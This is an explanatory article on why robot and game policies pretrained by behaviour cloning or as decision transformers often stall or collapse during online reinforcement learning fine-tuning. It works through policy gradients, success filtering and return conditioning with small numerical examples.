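# Why policies pretrained by imitation stop improving under online reinforcement learning

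## What is a policy pretrained by imitation, and what changes when it meets rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program makes a series of decisions and adjusts its behaviour according to numerical rewards. In imitation learning, a neural network instead trains on recordings of people or other programs and learns to predict their next action. Many systems that control robots or play games are now trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The second stage often adds little and sometimes makes the system worse.

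### States, rewards and returns

A reinforcement learning task runs in time steps. At each step the environment is in some *state* s. For a robot arm plugging in a charger, the state might be the joint angles and the position of the plug. The program chooses an *action* a, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward* r. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. This setup is called a Markov decision process, "Markov" because the current state contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next.

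A *policy*, written π, is the rule that picks the actions. In modern systems it is a neural network that outputs a probability π(a | s) for each action a in each state s. A *sequence policy* also reads earlier states and actions, usually with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number a little below 1. Since chance plays a part in both the policy and the environment, one policy earns different returns in different episodes, and the quantity to maximise is the average, the *expected return*:

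J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

E is the average over episodes that π itself generates. In the robot experiments in *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), the final reward is 1 if a human supervisor marks the episode as a success and 0 if they mark it as a failure, and every other reward is 0. Without discounting, J is then the success rate. With γ = 0.9, a success at the third step is worth 0.81 and one at the eleventh about 0.35, so faster successes count for more.

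### Behaviour cloning and the imitation loss

Behaviour cloning (BC) ignores rewards. It takes a dataset of state-action pairs and treats each recorded action as the right answer for its state. As Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts it, the policy becomes a classifier with states as inputs and actions as labels. Training lowers the average, over the dataset, of

−log π(a | s)

which is small when the policy gives the recorded action a high probability. This is the *imitation loss*, and it comes in three common forms.

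For discrete actions, the loss is the *cross-entropy*. If the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 0.5, the loss on that example is 0.69; at 0.05 it is 3.0. Continuous actions can use the same loss if they are first made discrete. RT-2, the 2023 Google DeepMind model that started the current line of robot models, divides each dimension of movement into 256 bins and gives each bin a token, so the network predicts a motion the way a language model predicts a piece of a word.

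The second form keeps the action continuous. The network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of the action, and the loss is the *negative log-likelihood* of a Gaussian (a bell curve):

−log π(a | s) = (a − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ + constant

The first term penalizes errors, more heavily when σ is small, and the second penalizes a large σ. For an error of 0.2, the first term is 0.5 if σ = 0.2 and 2.0 if σ = 0.1. The best σ matches the typical size of the error, so a network that learns σ narrows its distribution as its predictions improve. *Online Decision Transformer* (2022) uses this form.

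If σ is constant, the log σ term no longer matters and the loss reduces to (a − μ)² times a constant. This is the *squared error*, the third form. A policy trained with this loss is often deterministic, outputting only μ.

The forms differ most when the data contain several reasonable actions for one state. If half of the drivers in a dataset steer left around a post and half steer right, the policy with the lowest squared error drives straight at it. A distribution over bins can give high probability to both left and right. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) found in *RvS* that discretised outputs matched or beat a single Gaussian across five goal-reaching tasks.

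Flow matching is a newer way to represent several peaks in the action distribution without dividing actions into bins. Training takes a recorded action a, draws random noise z and a number u between 0 and 1, and forms the mixture (1 − u)z + ua. It then trains the network to output the direction a − z, again with a squared error. At run time, the network starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted directions in small steps to reach an action. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) rightly treats this as behaviour cloning with a different formula, because it fits the recorded actions and uses no reward.

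A low imitation loss is therefore evidence of good prediction, but only indirect evidence of good performance. Emmons and colleagues tried to use held-out loss to choose training settings for a simulated kitchen robot. The loss correlated with the final score on all three of their datasets, but the strength of the correlation varied so much that they judged it unreliable for this purpose.

### Decision transformers and robot models

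A *decision transformer* is a sequence policy that does receive information about rewards, as an input. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, first go through every recorded episode and compute the *return-to-go* at each step, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. They then lay the episode out as a sequence of triples:

return-to-go, state, action, return-to-go, state, action, …

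The transformer takes the last K steps (3K tokens) as input and learns to predict each action from the tokens before it. The loss is cross-entropy for discrete actions and squared error for continuous ones. Each action is labelled with the return the episode went on to earn, whether or not that return was good, so the network learns what behaviour tends to accompany each level of return.

To run the trained model, a user picks a target return, perhaps 10, and feeds it in with the first state. The model outputs an action. If the environment gives a reward of 3, the program subtracts it from the target, and the next input is a return-to-go of 7 with the new state. This repeats until the episode ends. *Multi-Environment Pretraining Enables Transfer to Action Limited Datasets* (Venuto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a variant in which the network also predicts the return-to-go, with a second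 cross-entropy term, and the program picks an optimistic value from that prediction at every step. In both versions, the reward indicates which kind of behaviour the network should reproduce, but the loss still measures only how well the network reproduces that behaviour.

Today's large policies pretrained by imitation are *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs. A VLA starts from a model pretrained on images and text and learns to output robot movements, typically predicting a *chunk* of future actions at once. For example, Xu and colleagues at Physical Intelligence build on a model that outputs 50 actions for one second of control. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that most recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and that π0 alone was trained on about 10,000 hours of data from human-operated robots. Flow matching is the current default for generating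 actions among the leading systems.

*RL²-VLA* (2026) sets out the two objectives for such a model. Pretraining maximises the average log-probability of recorded action chunks, given the camera images and the instruction. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. Both objectives train the same network, but pretraining averages over a fixed dataset, while reinforcement learning averages over the policy's own behaviour.

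A cloned policy's performance is limited by the quality and coverage of the human demonstrations, which can be noisy or inconsistent on precise tasks. The case for a second stage is that practice with rewards can overcome this limit. Xu and colleagues raised the success rate on a difficult screw-insertion task from 20% to 65%, though they did so by freezing the VLA's weights and training a small separate network on top of it.

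### Learning from interaction

*Offline* data are collected beforehand. *Online* interaction means running the current policy in the environment and recording what happens. *Offline-to-online fine-tuning* trains a policy on offline data, then continues training it through online interaction. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that the task stays the same across this switch. The data, however, change abruptly from a fixed outside collection to the policy's own experience.

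That experience goes into a *replay buffer*, a store from which training draws its batches. The buffer may start empty or with the offline dataset. The online decision transformer starts with offline data and gradually replaces it with new episodes, as *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) describes.

The algorithm determines whether old experience is usable. An *on-policy* method has to learn from actions that the current policy chose, so its data become outdated after each round of updates. An *off-policy* method can learn from actions from any source, including human demonstrations. This is a large advantage on real robots, where every attempt takes time and wears out the hardware. Xu and colleagues use a buffer that combines attempts by the VLA, attempts by the network being trained, and human interventions.

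Most off-policy methods rely on a *critic*, or *Q-function*, which is a network Q(s, a) that estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Suppose the charger plug has caught on the rim of the socket. The policy pushes on with probability 0.75 and backs off to realign with probability 0.25. The critic's estimates are 0.2 for pushing and 0.6 for realigning, so the policy's average value in this state is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. The *advantage* of an action is its value minus this average, so realigning has an advantage of +0.3 and pushing has an advantage of −0.1.

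A method that uses rewards will shift probability towards realigning. If the demonstrators pushed three times out of four, behaviour cloning will leave the probabilities at 0.75 for pushing and 0.25 for realigning, because those values minimise the imitation loss.

The critic learns its estimates by *temporal-difference learning*, which updates an estimate after a single step rather than at the end of the episode. Suppose the robot realigns, receives no reward yet, and reaches a state where the critic's estimate for the next action is 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the target for realigning is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The temporal-difference error is this target minus the old estimate of 0.6, or 0.12. A step size of 0.5 moves the estimate halfway to the target, to 0.66. *Q-learning* computes the target from the highest-valued next action, while *actor-critic* methods, which train a policy and a critic together,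 generally use an action from the policy.

In both cases one estimate depends on another. This is efficient, but if the next action is *out-of-distribution*, meaning that the data rarely or never contain it in that state, nothing corrects a wrong value. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) note in *D4RL* that good off-policy algorithms can produce diverging Q-values when they train only on an expert's trajectories and collect no data of their own.

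### Scores, stalls and collapses

Much of the evidence on fine-tuning comes from D4RL, the collection of simulated tasks and datasets that Fu and colleagues published. Raw returns differ wildly between tasks, so results usually appear as a *normalised score*:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

Returns are normalized so that a random policy scores 0 and the reference expert scores 100. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a random return of −280.18 and an expert return of 12,135.0, so a return of 5,000 scores 100 × 5,280.18 / 12,415.18, or about 42.5. Some policies outperform the expert and score above 100. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze, the reward is 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise, and papers report how often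 the robot arrives.

In the locomotion datasets used throughout the literature, "medium" holds a million steps from one half-trained policy, "medium-replay" holds the whole replay buffer from training such a policy, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data in equal parts. The mix of data matters for sequence policies. On HalfCheetah, Chen and colleagues' decision transformer scored 42.6 with medium data, and plain behaviour cloning scored 43.1. The scores were 86.8 and 59.9 with medium-expert data, and 36.6 and 4.3 with medium-replay data. The return-to-go input seems to help when the data contain good and bad behaviour to tell apart, and it adds little when all the data come from one policy.

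Fine-tuning can disappoint in several ways, and a single final score will not always tell them apart. A *stall* is fine-tuning that brings little or no gain. A *collapse* is a fall below the pretrained level, which may or may not reverse. Slow improvement is a real gain that arrives late. Li and colleagues offer two measures that help. *Stability* is the lowest performance during fine-tuning minus a reference level, with a maximum of zero. *Plasticity* is the best performance minus the worst. Here are four invented runs that all start from a score of 50, with 50 as the reference level:

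| Run | Lowest | Highest | Last | Stability | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 49 | 52 | 51 | −1 | 3 |
| Collapse, no recovery | 20 | 50 | 20 | −30 | 30 |
| Collapse, then recovery | 20 | 80 | 80 | −30 | 60 |
| Slow improvement | 50 | 58 | 58 | 0 | 8 |

In each row, the starting score plus stability plus plasticity equals the highest score. Plasticity is 30 in the second row although the policy never improved, because the measure ignores whether the best score came before or after the worst. Judging whether a policy improved therefore requires the last score or, better, the whole curve. Li and colleagues also set their reference level at the pretrained policy's return or the dataset's average return, whichever is higher, so a policy whose return is below the dataset's average has negative stability even before fine-tuning.

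The literature contains clear cases of each kind of fall. Islam and colleagues report policies whose performance fell to near zero and stayed there when cloning continued on online data alone. *Cal-QL* (2023) reports that conservative Q-learning, which uses a deliberately pessimistic critic, loses performance as soon as fine-tuning begins, and calls this "initial unlearning." The paper's own method largely avoids the drop and recovers quickly from what remains.

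Slow improvement is harder to distinguish from a stall, because the two curves can look alike for a long time and whether a policy counts as stalled depends on the training budget. *Cal-QL* also found that performance generally rose more slowly when a larger share of each training batch came from the offline dataset. Islam and colleagues gave their simulated agents a million environment steps, which is enough time for a gradual rise to show. Xu and colleagues had at most a few hours of robot time, so a policy that needs a million steps to improve would have counted as stalled in their experiments.

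## Why does predicting actions well not raise the return?

Behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning can both train a network by raising the log-probability of some actions, which lowers the probability of others because probabilities sum to 1. They differ in which actions they make more likely and by how much, so a policy can keep fitting its data better while its return stays the same.

### The two gradients

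Training changes a network's weights in small steps along a *gradient*, the list of slopes of some quantity with respect to each weight. Write ∇log π(a | s) for the gradient of the log-probability of action a in state s. A step in this direction makes a more likely in s. Lowering the imitation loss means following

average over recorded pairs (s, a) of ∇log π(a | s)

Every recorded pair has the same weight, so a demonstrator's fumble counts as much as the move that finished the task.

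For the return, start with a task that has one state and one step, in which action a earns r(a). The expected return is J = Σ π(a) r(a), summed over the actions, and its gradient is Σ r(a) ∇π(a). Since the derivative of log x is 1/x, ∇π(a) equals π(a) ∇log π(a), and therefore

∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a)

This is an average over the policy's own actions, with each action weighted by its reward. It is the simplest *policy gradient*. OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation*, a teaching guide to the field, carries the derivation through for whole episodes. An episode's probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Only the policy's part depends on the weights, so the environment's part drops out, and a program can estimate the gradient from *rollouts* (episodes run with the current policy) without any model of the environment. In the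 form most algorithms use, the weight is the advantage:

average over the policy's own states and actions of A(s, a) ∇log π(a | s)

The imitation gradient can also take this form, as an average over the policy's own outputs (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *On the Generalization of SFT*). The "reward" is then 1 for an exact match with the recorded output and 0 for anything else, multiplied by 1/π, where π is the probability the policy gives that output. Cloning is thus a kind of reinforcement learning whose task is copying. The factor 1/π compensates for how rarely the policy samples some actions. For example, it samples an action of probability 0.01 about once in a hundred tries, and that action gets a weight of 100.

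Wu and colleagues regard this factor as a defect because it causes large updates toward outputs to which the network assigns very low probability. They cancel it by multiplying the loss by π. On five mathematics benchmarks, ordinary cloning raised the average accuracy of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters from 15.9% to 18.0%, while their version raised it to 31.6% without using rewards. Their change alters how strongly each recorded output affects training, but the network still learns only from those outputs.

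### Where the imitation loss leads

Let p(a | s) be the share of the recorded actions in state s that are a. The average cross-entropy in that state splits into two parts:

−Σ p log π = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p / π)

The first part is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from p to π, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when π equals p and positive otherwise, so minimising cross-entropy means matching the behaviour in the data.

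When there are finitely many states and actions, this optimum can be calculated without a network. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability of an action in each state as the number of times the demonstrator took it there divided by the number of visits to that state.

No reward appears in either part, so flipping the sign of every reward in the dataset would leave the cloned policy unchanged. (A decision transformer does use returns, but only as an input.)

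### Cloning the policy's own actions

Now suppose that fine-tuning collects fresh rollouts from the current policy and clones all of them, good and bad. The recorded actions come from π itself, so the expected gradient in any state is

Σ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) = ∇ Σ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

The first step uses ∇π = π ∇log π again. The last step holds because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The result holds in every state, so it does not matter which states the policy visits. The KL divergence gives the same result because p already equals π, so the loss is at its minimum.

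A real batch is finite, so its action frequencies differ from π by chance, and cloning moves the network towards those frequencies. OpenAI makes a related point about policy gradients, that terms with zero mean but nonzero variance only add noise to the estimate. When a policy clones its own unfiltered rollouts, the whole update has zero mean and is therefore noise. The return may go up or down after any one batch, but the updates don't consistently push it either way.

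The identity is also why the advantage can replace the reward in the policy gradient. Subtracting the policy's average value in a state changes every action's weight by the same constant. That constant multiplies an expectation of zero, so the expected gradient stays the same. Only differences in reward between actions provide a useful signal.

### Three actions

Suppose a task has one state and three actions, A, B and C, which earn 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. The demonstrators mostly chose A, and the cloned policy chooses the three actions with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Its expected return is 0.14 + 0.145 + 0.01 = 0.295. If we refit the policy to its own fresh actions, their expected frequencies are again 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, so the expected return stays at 0.295. In a batch of 100 actions, the probability that C never appears is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Fitting the policy exactly to such a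 batch would remove the best action.

The policy gradient does better, but slowly. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per action, a *logit*, and turns the three logits into probabilities with the usual softmax function. The gradient of J with respect to the logit of action a is then π(a) × (r(a) − J), the action's probability times its advantage:

| Action | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Gradient on the logit |
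|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.2 | −0.095 | −0.0665 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.5 | +0.205 | +0.0595 |
| C | 0.01 | 1.0 | +0.705 | +0.0071 |

C has by far the largest advantage, but B's logit rises more than eight times as fast as C's because the policy so rarely tries C. A step of size 1 gives probabilities of about 0.673, 0.316 and 0.010, and a return of 0.303.

The probability of C can fall before it rises. At probabilities of 0.39, 0.60 and 0.01, which are close to where the policy passes on its way up, the same step lowers the probability of C from 0.0100 to 0.0099, because the logit of B rises much faster than the logit of C. These calculations assume the exact gradient. An algorithm that estimates the gradient from samples also has to wait until it samples C. The learning curve can therefore appear to stall even with the right objective.

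Imitation is much faster than the policy gradient when someone else supplies the action. A single recorded example of C gives a gradient of (−0.70, −0.29, +0.99) on the logits, and its push on C is about 140 times that of the policy gradient. This is a good reason to pretrain on demonstrations. However, the speed is useful only when the recorded action is good, which the imitation loss does not measure.

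With continuous actions, the best action may lie between the recorded ones. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* tests a one-step task with actions from −1 to 1. The reward is (a + 1)² up to a = 0 and 1 − 2a beyond it, so it peaks at 1 when a is 0. The offline actions all lie near −1, where the reward is about 0, or near 1, where it is about −1. An online decision transformer never found the peak. It kept training by supervised prediction, which doesn't indicate which way to move the action to raise the reward. The actor-critic method DDPG found the peak quickly because the slope of its critic's estimate gives that direction.

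### The states the policy reaches

Longer tasks have a second mismatch that the one-state example leaves out. The imitation loss averages over the states in the dataset, while the return depends on the states the trained policy reaches. A robot that drifts slightly off the demonstrated path may soon receive camera images unlike any in its training data, and its next prediction is then likely to be worse.

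Rare mistakes can add up over a long episode. Suppose an episode has H steps, each with a reward of at most 1, and the cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is still on the demonstrator's path. Assume, pessimistically, that it earns nothing from its first mistake onward. A first mistake at step t then loses at most the H − t + 1 remaining rewards, and summing over the steps gives an expected loss of at most εH(H + 1)/2. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 5 out of a possible 100 when H = 100, and about 20 out of 200 when H = 200. Doubling the episode length roughly quadruples the bound, even though the policy predicts each action as accurately as before.

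Wagenmaker and colleagues give a formal version for finite problems, which they take from *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020):

J(demonstrator) − E[J(cloned policy)] ≲ H² S log T / T

Here H is again the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of possible states, and T is the number of demonstrated episodes. E averages over which demonstrations end up in the dataset, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". More demonstrations shrink the shortfall almost in proportion. A matching lower limit also holds. For any method that learns from such demonstrations without rewards, there is a task and demonstrator for which the shortfall is at least of order H²S/T, or of order H if that is smaller. So in this setting, no method can improve much on plain cloning without using rewards.

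The shortfall does not always grow quadratically with H. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study policies that use the same parameters at every step, as neural networks usually do, and train them with the log loss. If the demonstrator is deterministic and the network can represent it, the shortfall grows only linearly with H. If the total reward per episode is also capped, the shortfall does not grow with H. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, lengthening the task did not increase the normalised shortfall. However, they prove that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable when the demonstrator chooses at random among several actions.

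Compounding errors are therefore a real risk of imitation, but not an inevitable one. They also cannot fully explain a stall, because all these bounds compare the cloned policy with its demonstrator. Even if the shortfall fell to zero in the three-action task, the return would still be 0.295.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, bound how far the return of a policy like the decision transformer can fall below that of the ideal policy. The bound is proportional to the largest ratio of how often the ideal policy visits a state to how often that state appears in the data. It also scales with the square root of the loss, so halving the loss lowers the bound by only about 30%.

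Testing on held-out demonstrations does not remove the problem, because the states in them also come from the demonstrator. On real robots, validation loss is an unreliable guide even to action error. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compared validation results with 930 trials on a low-cost arm. For flow-matching policies and the closely related diffusion policies, validation loss and action error moved in opposite directions.

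Online interaction supplies the missing states, and DAgger is an established method that uses them well. As Foster and colleagues describe it, the learner acts, and the expert then labels every state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken. A policy that clones its own rollouts gets the new states without expert labels, so after a mistake it trains on whatever it did next.

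### When the objectives agree

If the demonstrator is close to optimal, copying it and maximising the return give nearly the same result, so cloning may be enough. The other case where predicting actions well can raise the return is when the data is filtered or weighted by reward.

The zero identity fails when a program keeps only the episodes that ended well. Its proof requires each action to be sampled from π(a | s), and the actions that survive this filtering no longer follow that distribution. OpenAI's *Extra Material* gives the example of a person who chooses each morning between jogging and going to work early. Each is equally likely beforehand, but none of the days on which the person went to work early include a jog.

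Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove that when rewards are 0 or 1, the policy gradient equals the imitation gradient on the successes multiplied by the success rate. Failed rollouts have a reward of 0 and drop out of the policy gradient, while every success has the same weight. In the three-action task, suppose A, B and C succeed with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. Their shares of the successes are then about 0.475, 0.492 and 0.034. Cloning the successes gives an initial gradient of (−0.225, +0.202, +0.024) on the logits, which is the earlier policy gradient divided by the success rate of 0.295.

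Corrêa and colleagues also tested this on a language model with 4 billion parameters. The model tried to solve 1,000 block-stacking puzzles, and a program checked its plans. The next generation trained on the shortest valid plan found so far for each solved puzzle. After five generations, the average number of solved puzzles had risen from 52 to 154. Without this filtering, it rose to 79, although the last generation trained on 4,017 attempts instead of 356.

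Under the zero identity, fresh, unselected samples should produce no gain, yet there was still a smaller one. Corrêa and colleagues attribute it to better command of the puzzle notation and instructions. Some selection may also have remained, because five passes over 1,000 puzzles would have produced 5,000 attempts. Either way, filtering accounts for most of the improvement.

Repeated filtering can go a long way. These are the exact results for the three-action task with unlimited samples:

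| Policy | A | B | C | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clone | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.295 |
| After cloning all its own actions | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.295 |
| After one round of cloning only successes | 0.475 | 0.492 | 0.034 | 0.375 |
| After five such rounds | 0.012 | 0.470 | 0.519 | 0.756 |

Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, give a formula for the gain when each rollout has a weight proportional to its return and all returns are positive. The expected return of the reweighted rollouts is

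J × (1 + variance of the return / J²)

With fixed rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, the variance is about 0.0235, and the formula gives the same rise from 0.295 to 0.375. The gain depends on how much the policy's actions vary. A policy that chose A 99% of the time and B otherwise would improve only from 0.203 to 0.207, and one that always took the same action in a deterministic environment would gain nothing. Reweighting also cannot raise the probability of an action from zero.

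Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general justification for cloning filtered data by showing that, with sparse rewards, it maximises a lower bound on the expected return. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a short proof. Let β be the policy that collected the data, and u the probability of an episode under π divided by its probability under β. The expected return of π is the average of u × reward over the data. Since u is always at least 1 + log u, replacing u with 1 + log u gives a lower bound. The only part of this bound that depends on π is the log-probability of the successful episodes.

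The two sides are equal when u = 1, which is when π is still the policy that collected the data. Starting from that policy, any change that raises the bound also raises the true return. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) adds that training on successes alone is stable because the objective has a maximum. If failures get negative weights, the objective may have no maximum, because the log-probability of a failed episode can fall without limit.

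However, the guarantee is only relative to β, so cloning old successes can lower the return of a policy that has improved since the data were collected. In block-stacking, a valid plan stays valid no matter how old it is. When luck affects the outcome, though, old successes include many poor actions that happened to work. If the policy in the last row of the table cloned the original policy's successes exactly, its return would fall from 0.756 to 0.375.

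## Can asking the model for a higher return make up for this?

Filtering discards episodes with low returns. A return-conditioned policy, such as a decision transformer, trains on all the episodes and takes the return as an input. The hope is that requesting a high return will produce the actions that earned it.

### The request as a filter

Let β be the policy that collected the data, and let g be the return from state s to the end of the episode. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the imitation loss is lowest when the policy gives each action its share of the recorded cases with that state and that return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use Bayes' rule to rewrite this share as

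π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

P(g | s, a) is how often return g followed action a in state s, and P(g | s) is how often g followed state s across all actions. So the learned policy is the old behaviour with more weight on actions that led to the requested return more often than average for that state.

In the three-action task with fixed rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, only C earns 1.0. C's weight is therefore 1/0.01 = 100, and asking the model for 1.0 raises C's probability from 0.01 to 1 in a single step, while the policy gradient barely changed it.

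Asking for a higher return helps less if the rewards are 0 or 1 and actions A, B and C succeed with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. Asking for a return of 1 is then the same as one round of cloning the successes, which raised the expected return only from 0.295 to 0.375. A and B also produce successes, so a success is weak evidence that the action was C.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proved that exact conditioning on a yes-or-no success can never lower the success rate, but it may raise it only slightly. If two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505 and the data contain each equally often, conditioning raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better action.

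The weight P(g | s, a) / P(g | s) also cannot exceed 1 / P(g | s). A large change in behaviour therefore requires asking for a return that is rare in the data, and the network has few examples of such returns to learn from.

In real networks, the achieved return also doesn't rise smoothly with the requested return. Emmons and colleagues trained a return-conditioned policy on a simulated walker, using data from one mediocre policy and one expert. A request for 100 produced a return of about 70, and a request for 110 produced about 105. The policy could imitate either source but nothing in between, and the researchers had to tune the request for each task.

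### When a request is safe

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a guarantee for tasks with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Write f(s) for the return requested in state s. The guarantee has three conditions:

- Return coverage: from every initial state, at least a share α_f of the episodes in the data earn exactly the requested return.
- Near-determinism: every action in every state has a usual reward and a usual next state, and the probability of a different reward or next state is at most ε.
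- Consistency: the request falls by each reward as it arrives, as it does in a decision transformer.

The shortfall between the request and the policy's actual return is then bounded:

E[f(s₁)] − J(π_f) ≤ ε (1/α_f + 2) H²

Here s₁ is the initial state and π_f is the policy that results from the requests. If the task is fully deterministic, ε is 0 and the policy achieves the return the user requests, provided the data contain that return. Requesting the best possible return then gives an optimal policy. This assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit.

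With some randomness, requesting a rare return becomes risky. Suppose H = 20 and ε = 0.001. If a quarter of the episodes earned the requested return, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 6 × 400 = 2.4. If only one in a hundred did, the limit is 40.8, which guarantees nothing because only 20 points are available.

### Counting on luck

A one-step task shows how randomness causes the failure. One action always returns 0.9. The other returns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Both actions appear equally often in the data, so the average return is 0.5.

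Suppose a user requests a return of 1, the highest in the data. The safe action never yields 1, so its probability given that return is 0.5 × 0 / 0.05 = 0. The policy always gambles, because every return of 1 in the data came from gambling, even though gambling rarely produces that return. Its average return is 0.1, far less than that of the behaviour it learned from. More data would not help, because the network has learned the conditional probabilities correctly.

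Here, asking for a return of 0.9 would solve the problem, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give a case that no request can solve. Two actions each return either 0 or 1. The good action returns 1 with probability 0.9 and makes up 10% of the data, while the bad action returns 1 with probability 0.1 and makes up the other 90%. Each action therefore accounts for half of the 1s in the data, so a policy asked for 1 picks each action half the time. Its average return is 0.5, while always picking the good action would average 0.9. Asking for 0 does worse.

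*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a similar gambling task and proves that, more generally, these policies can reliably achieve only goals that do not depend on the environment's randomness.

This is consistent with Russo's proof that conditioning on success is harmless, because the proof defines success differently. It covers returns between 0 and 1 if each episode is labeled a success with probability equal to its return. In the first gambling task, nine in ten safe episodes would then count as successes, along with one in ten gambles. Conditioning on the label would choose the safe action 90% of the time and earn 0.82 on average.

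Asking for a return above some threshold changes the criterion, which can help or hurt. Russo simulated 100 actions, of which 99 had an average reward of 0.5, with most results near 0 or 1, and one reliably gave a reward of about 0.9. A moderately high threshold picked out the reliable action better than the probabilistic labels did. A threshold very close to 1 favoured the volatile actions and lowered the average reward.

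### Good parts of different episodes

Return conditioning has a further weakness even in deterministic tasks. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for turning left at a junction. Some recorded episodes begin at the front door, and half of these reach the junction, where they all turn right and earn nothing. Other episodes begin at a side door, reach the same junction, turn left and earn the reward.

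The data contain all the information needed to earn 1 from the front door, but no episode that started there did so, and a request for 1 therefore has no meaning there. A request for 0 takes the robot to the junction half the time. The request is still 0 at the junction, because no reward has arrived, and the policy turns right. A counterexample by Brandfonbrener and colleagues has this structure. Earning 1 from the front door requires combining parts of different episodes, which is called *stitching*. Temporal-difference learning can do this because it passes the value of turning left back through the junction to the front door.

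Reading the history can make stitching harder. In a simulated navigation task of this kind, a decision transformer failed completely. Every recorded episode from its starting point had continued past the useful turn, and the transformer did the same. A policy that saw only the current state did almost as well as value-based methods, but it also failed when the researchers added episodes that led away from the junction.

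The amount of data needed can also grow exponentially with the length of the task. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which the first action leads to one of two branches. In the better branch, the right action earns 1 point per step but appears in the data only 10% of the time. In the worse branch, the right action earns half a point and appears 50% of the time.

A return of 5 then requires either five right actions in the better branch (probability about 0.1⁵) or ten in the worse one (about 0.5¹⁰). The second is almost 100 times as likely, so asking for a return of 5 sends the policy down the worse branch. Only a return above H/2 shows that an episode took the better branch, and for H = 20, fewer than one episode in ten billion reaches that. But about one episode in twenty contains the rewarding step in the better branch, which is enough for temporal-difference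 learning to start valuing it.

The same problem appeared with neural networks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues surrounded a goal with a ring of negative reward and collected data from a biased random walk. Most walks that reached the goal spent longer in the ring than at the goal, so high returns were very rare, and no return-conditioned policy learned to earn a positive return. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, these policies did well, though not as well as the best value-based method.

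Performance also depends on what the policy is asked for. On two datasets from a medium-sized AntMaze, Emmons and colleagues' policy scored 4.5 and 7.7 when they requested a return, and 58.1 and 67.3 when they gave it the goal's location. Giving the location requires extra knowledge about the task, but the results show that supervised learning can sometimes achieve what stitching would if the input is informative enough.

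### The slope that fine-tuning needs

*Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* argues that requesting high returns online and learning from the results often fails to fill the gaps, because a decision transformer learns the wrong derivative. It learns how the action changes with the requested return, ∂a/∂g, but improving an action requires knowing how the return changes with the action, ∂g/∂a. The first generally does not determine the second, because several different actions can earn the same return.

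The paper's one-state problem, with its hidden reward peak at a = 0, is an example. Of the dataset's 128 actions, 100 are close to −1, with returns just above 0, and 28 are between 0.5 and 1, with returns from 0 down to −1. As the return rises from −1 to 0, the recorded action falls from 1 to 0.5, then jumps to about −1 when the return is just above 0. Nothing in the data indicates which action would give a return of 1.

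The experiment nevertheless requests a return of 1 in every rollout. Suppose the network outputs −0.99, which earns 0.0001. *Hindsight return relabelling* replaces the requested return with the achieved one before training, so the network learns that −0.99 earns 0.0001. But the next rollout requests 1 again, and the relabelled example doesn't show which action earns that. The exploration noise, at most 0.01 in either direction, is too small to reach the peak by chance. DDPG succeeds here because its critic learns the slope of the reward from the same small variations.

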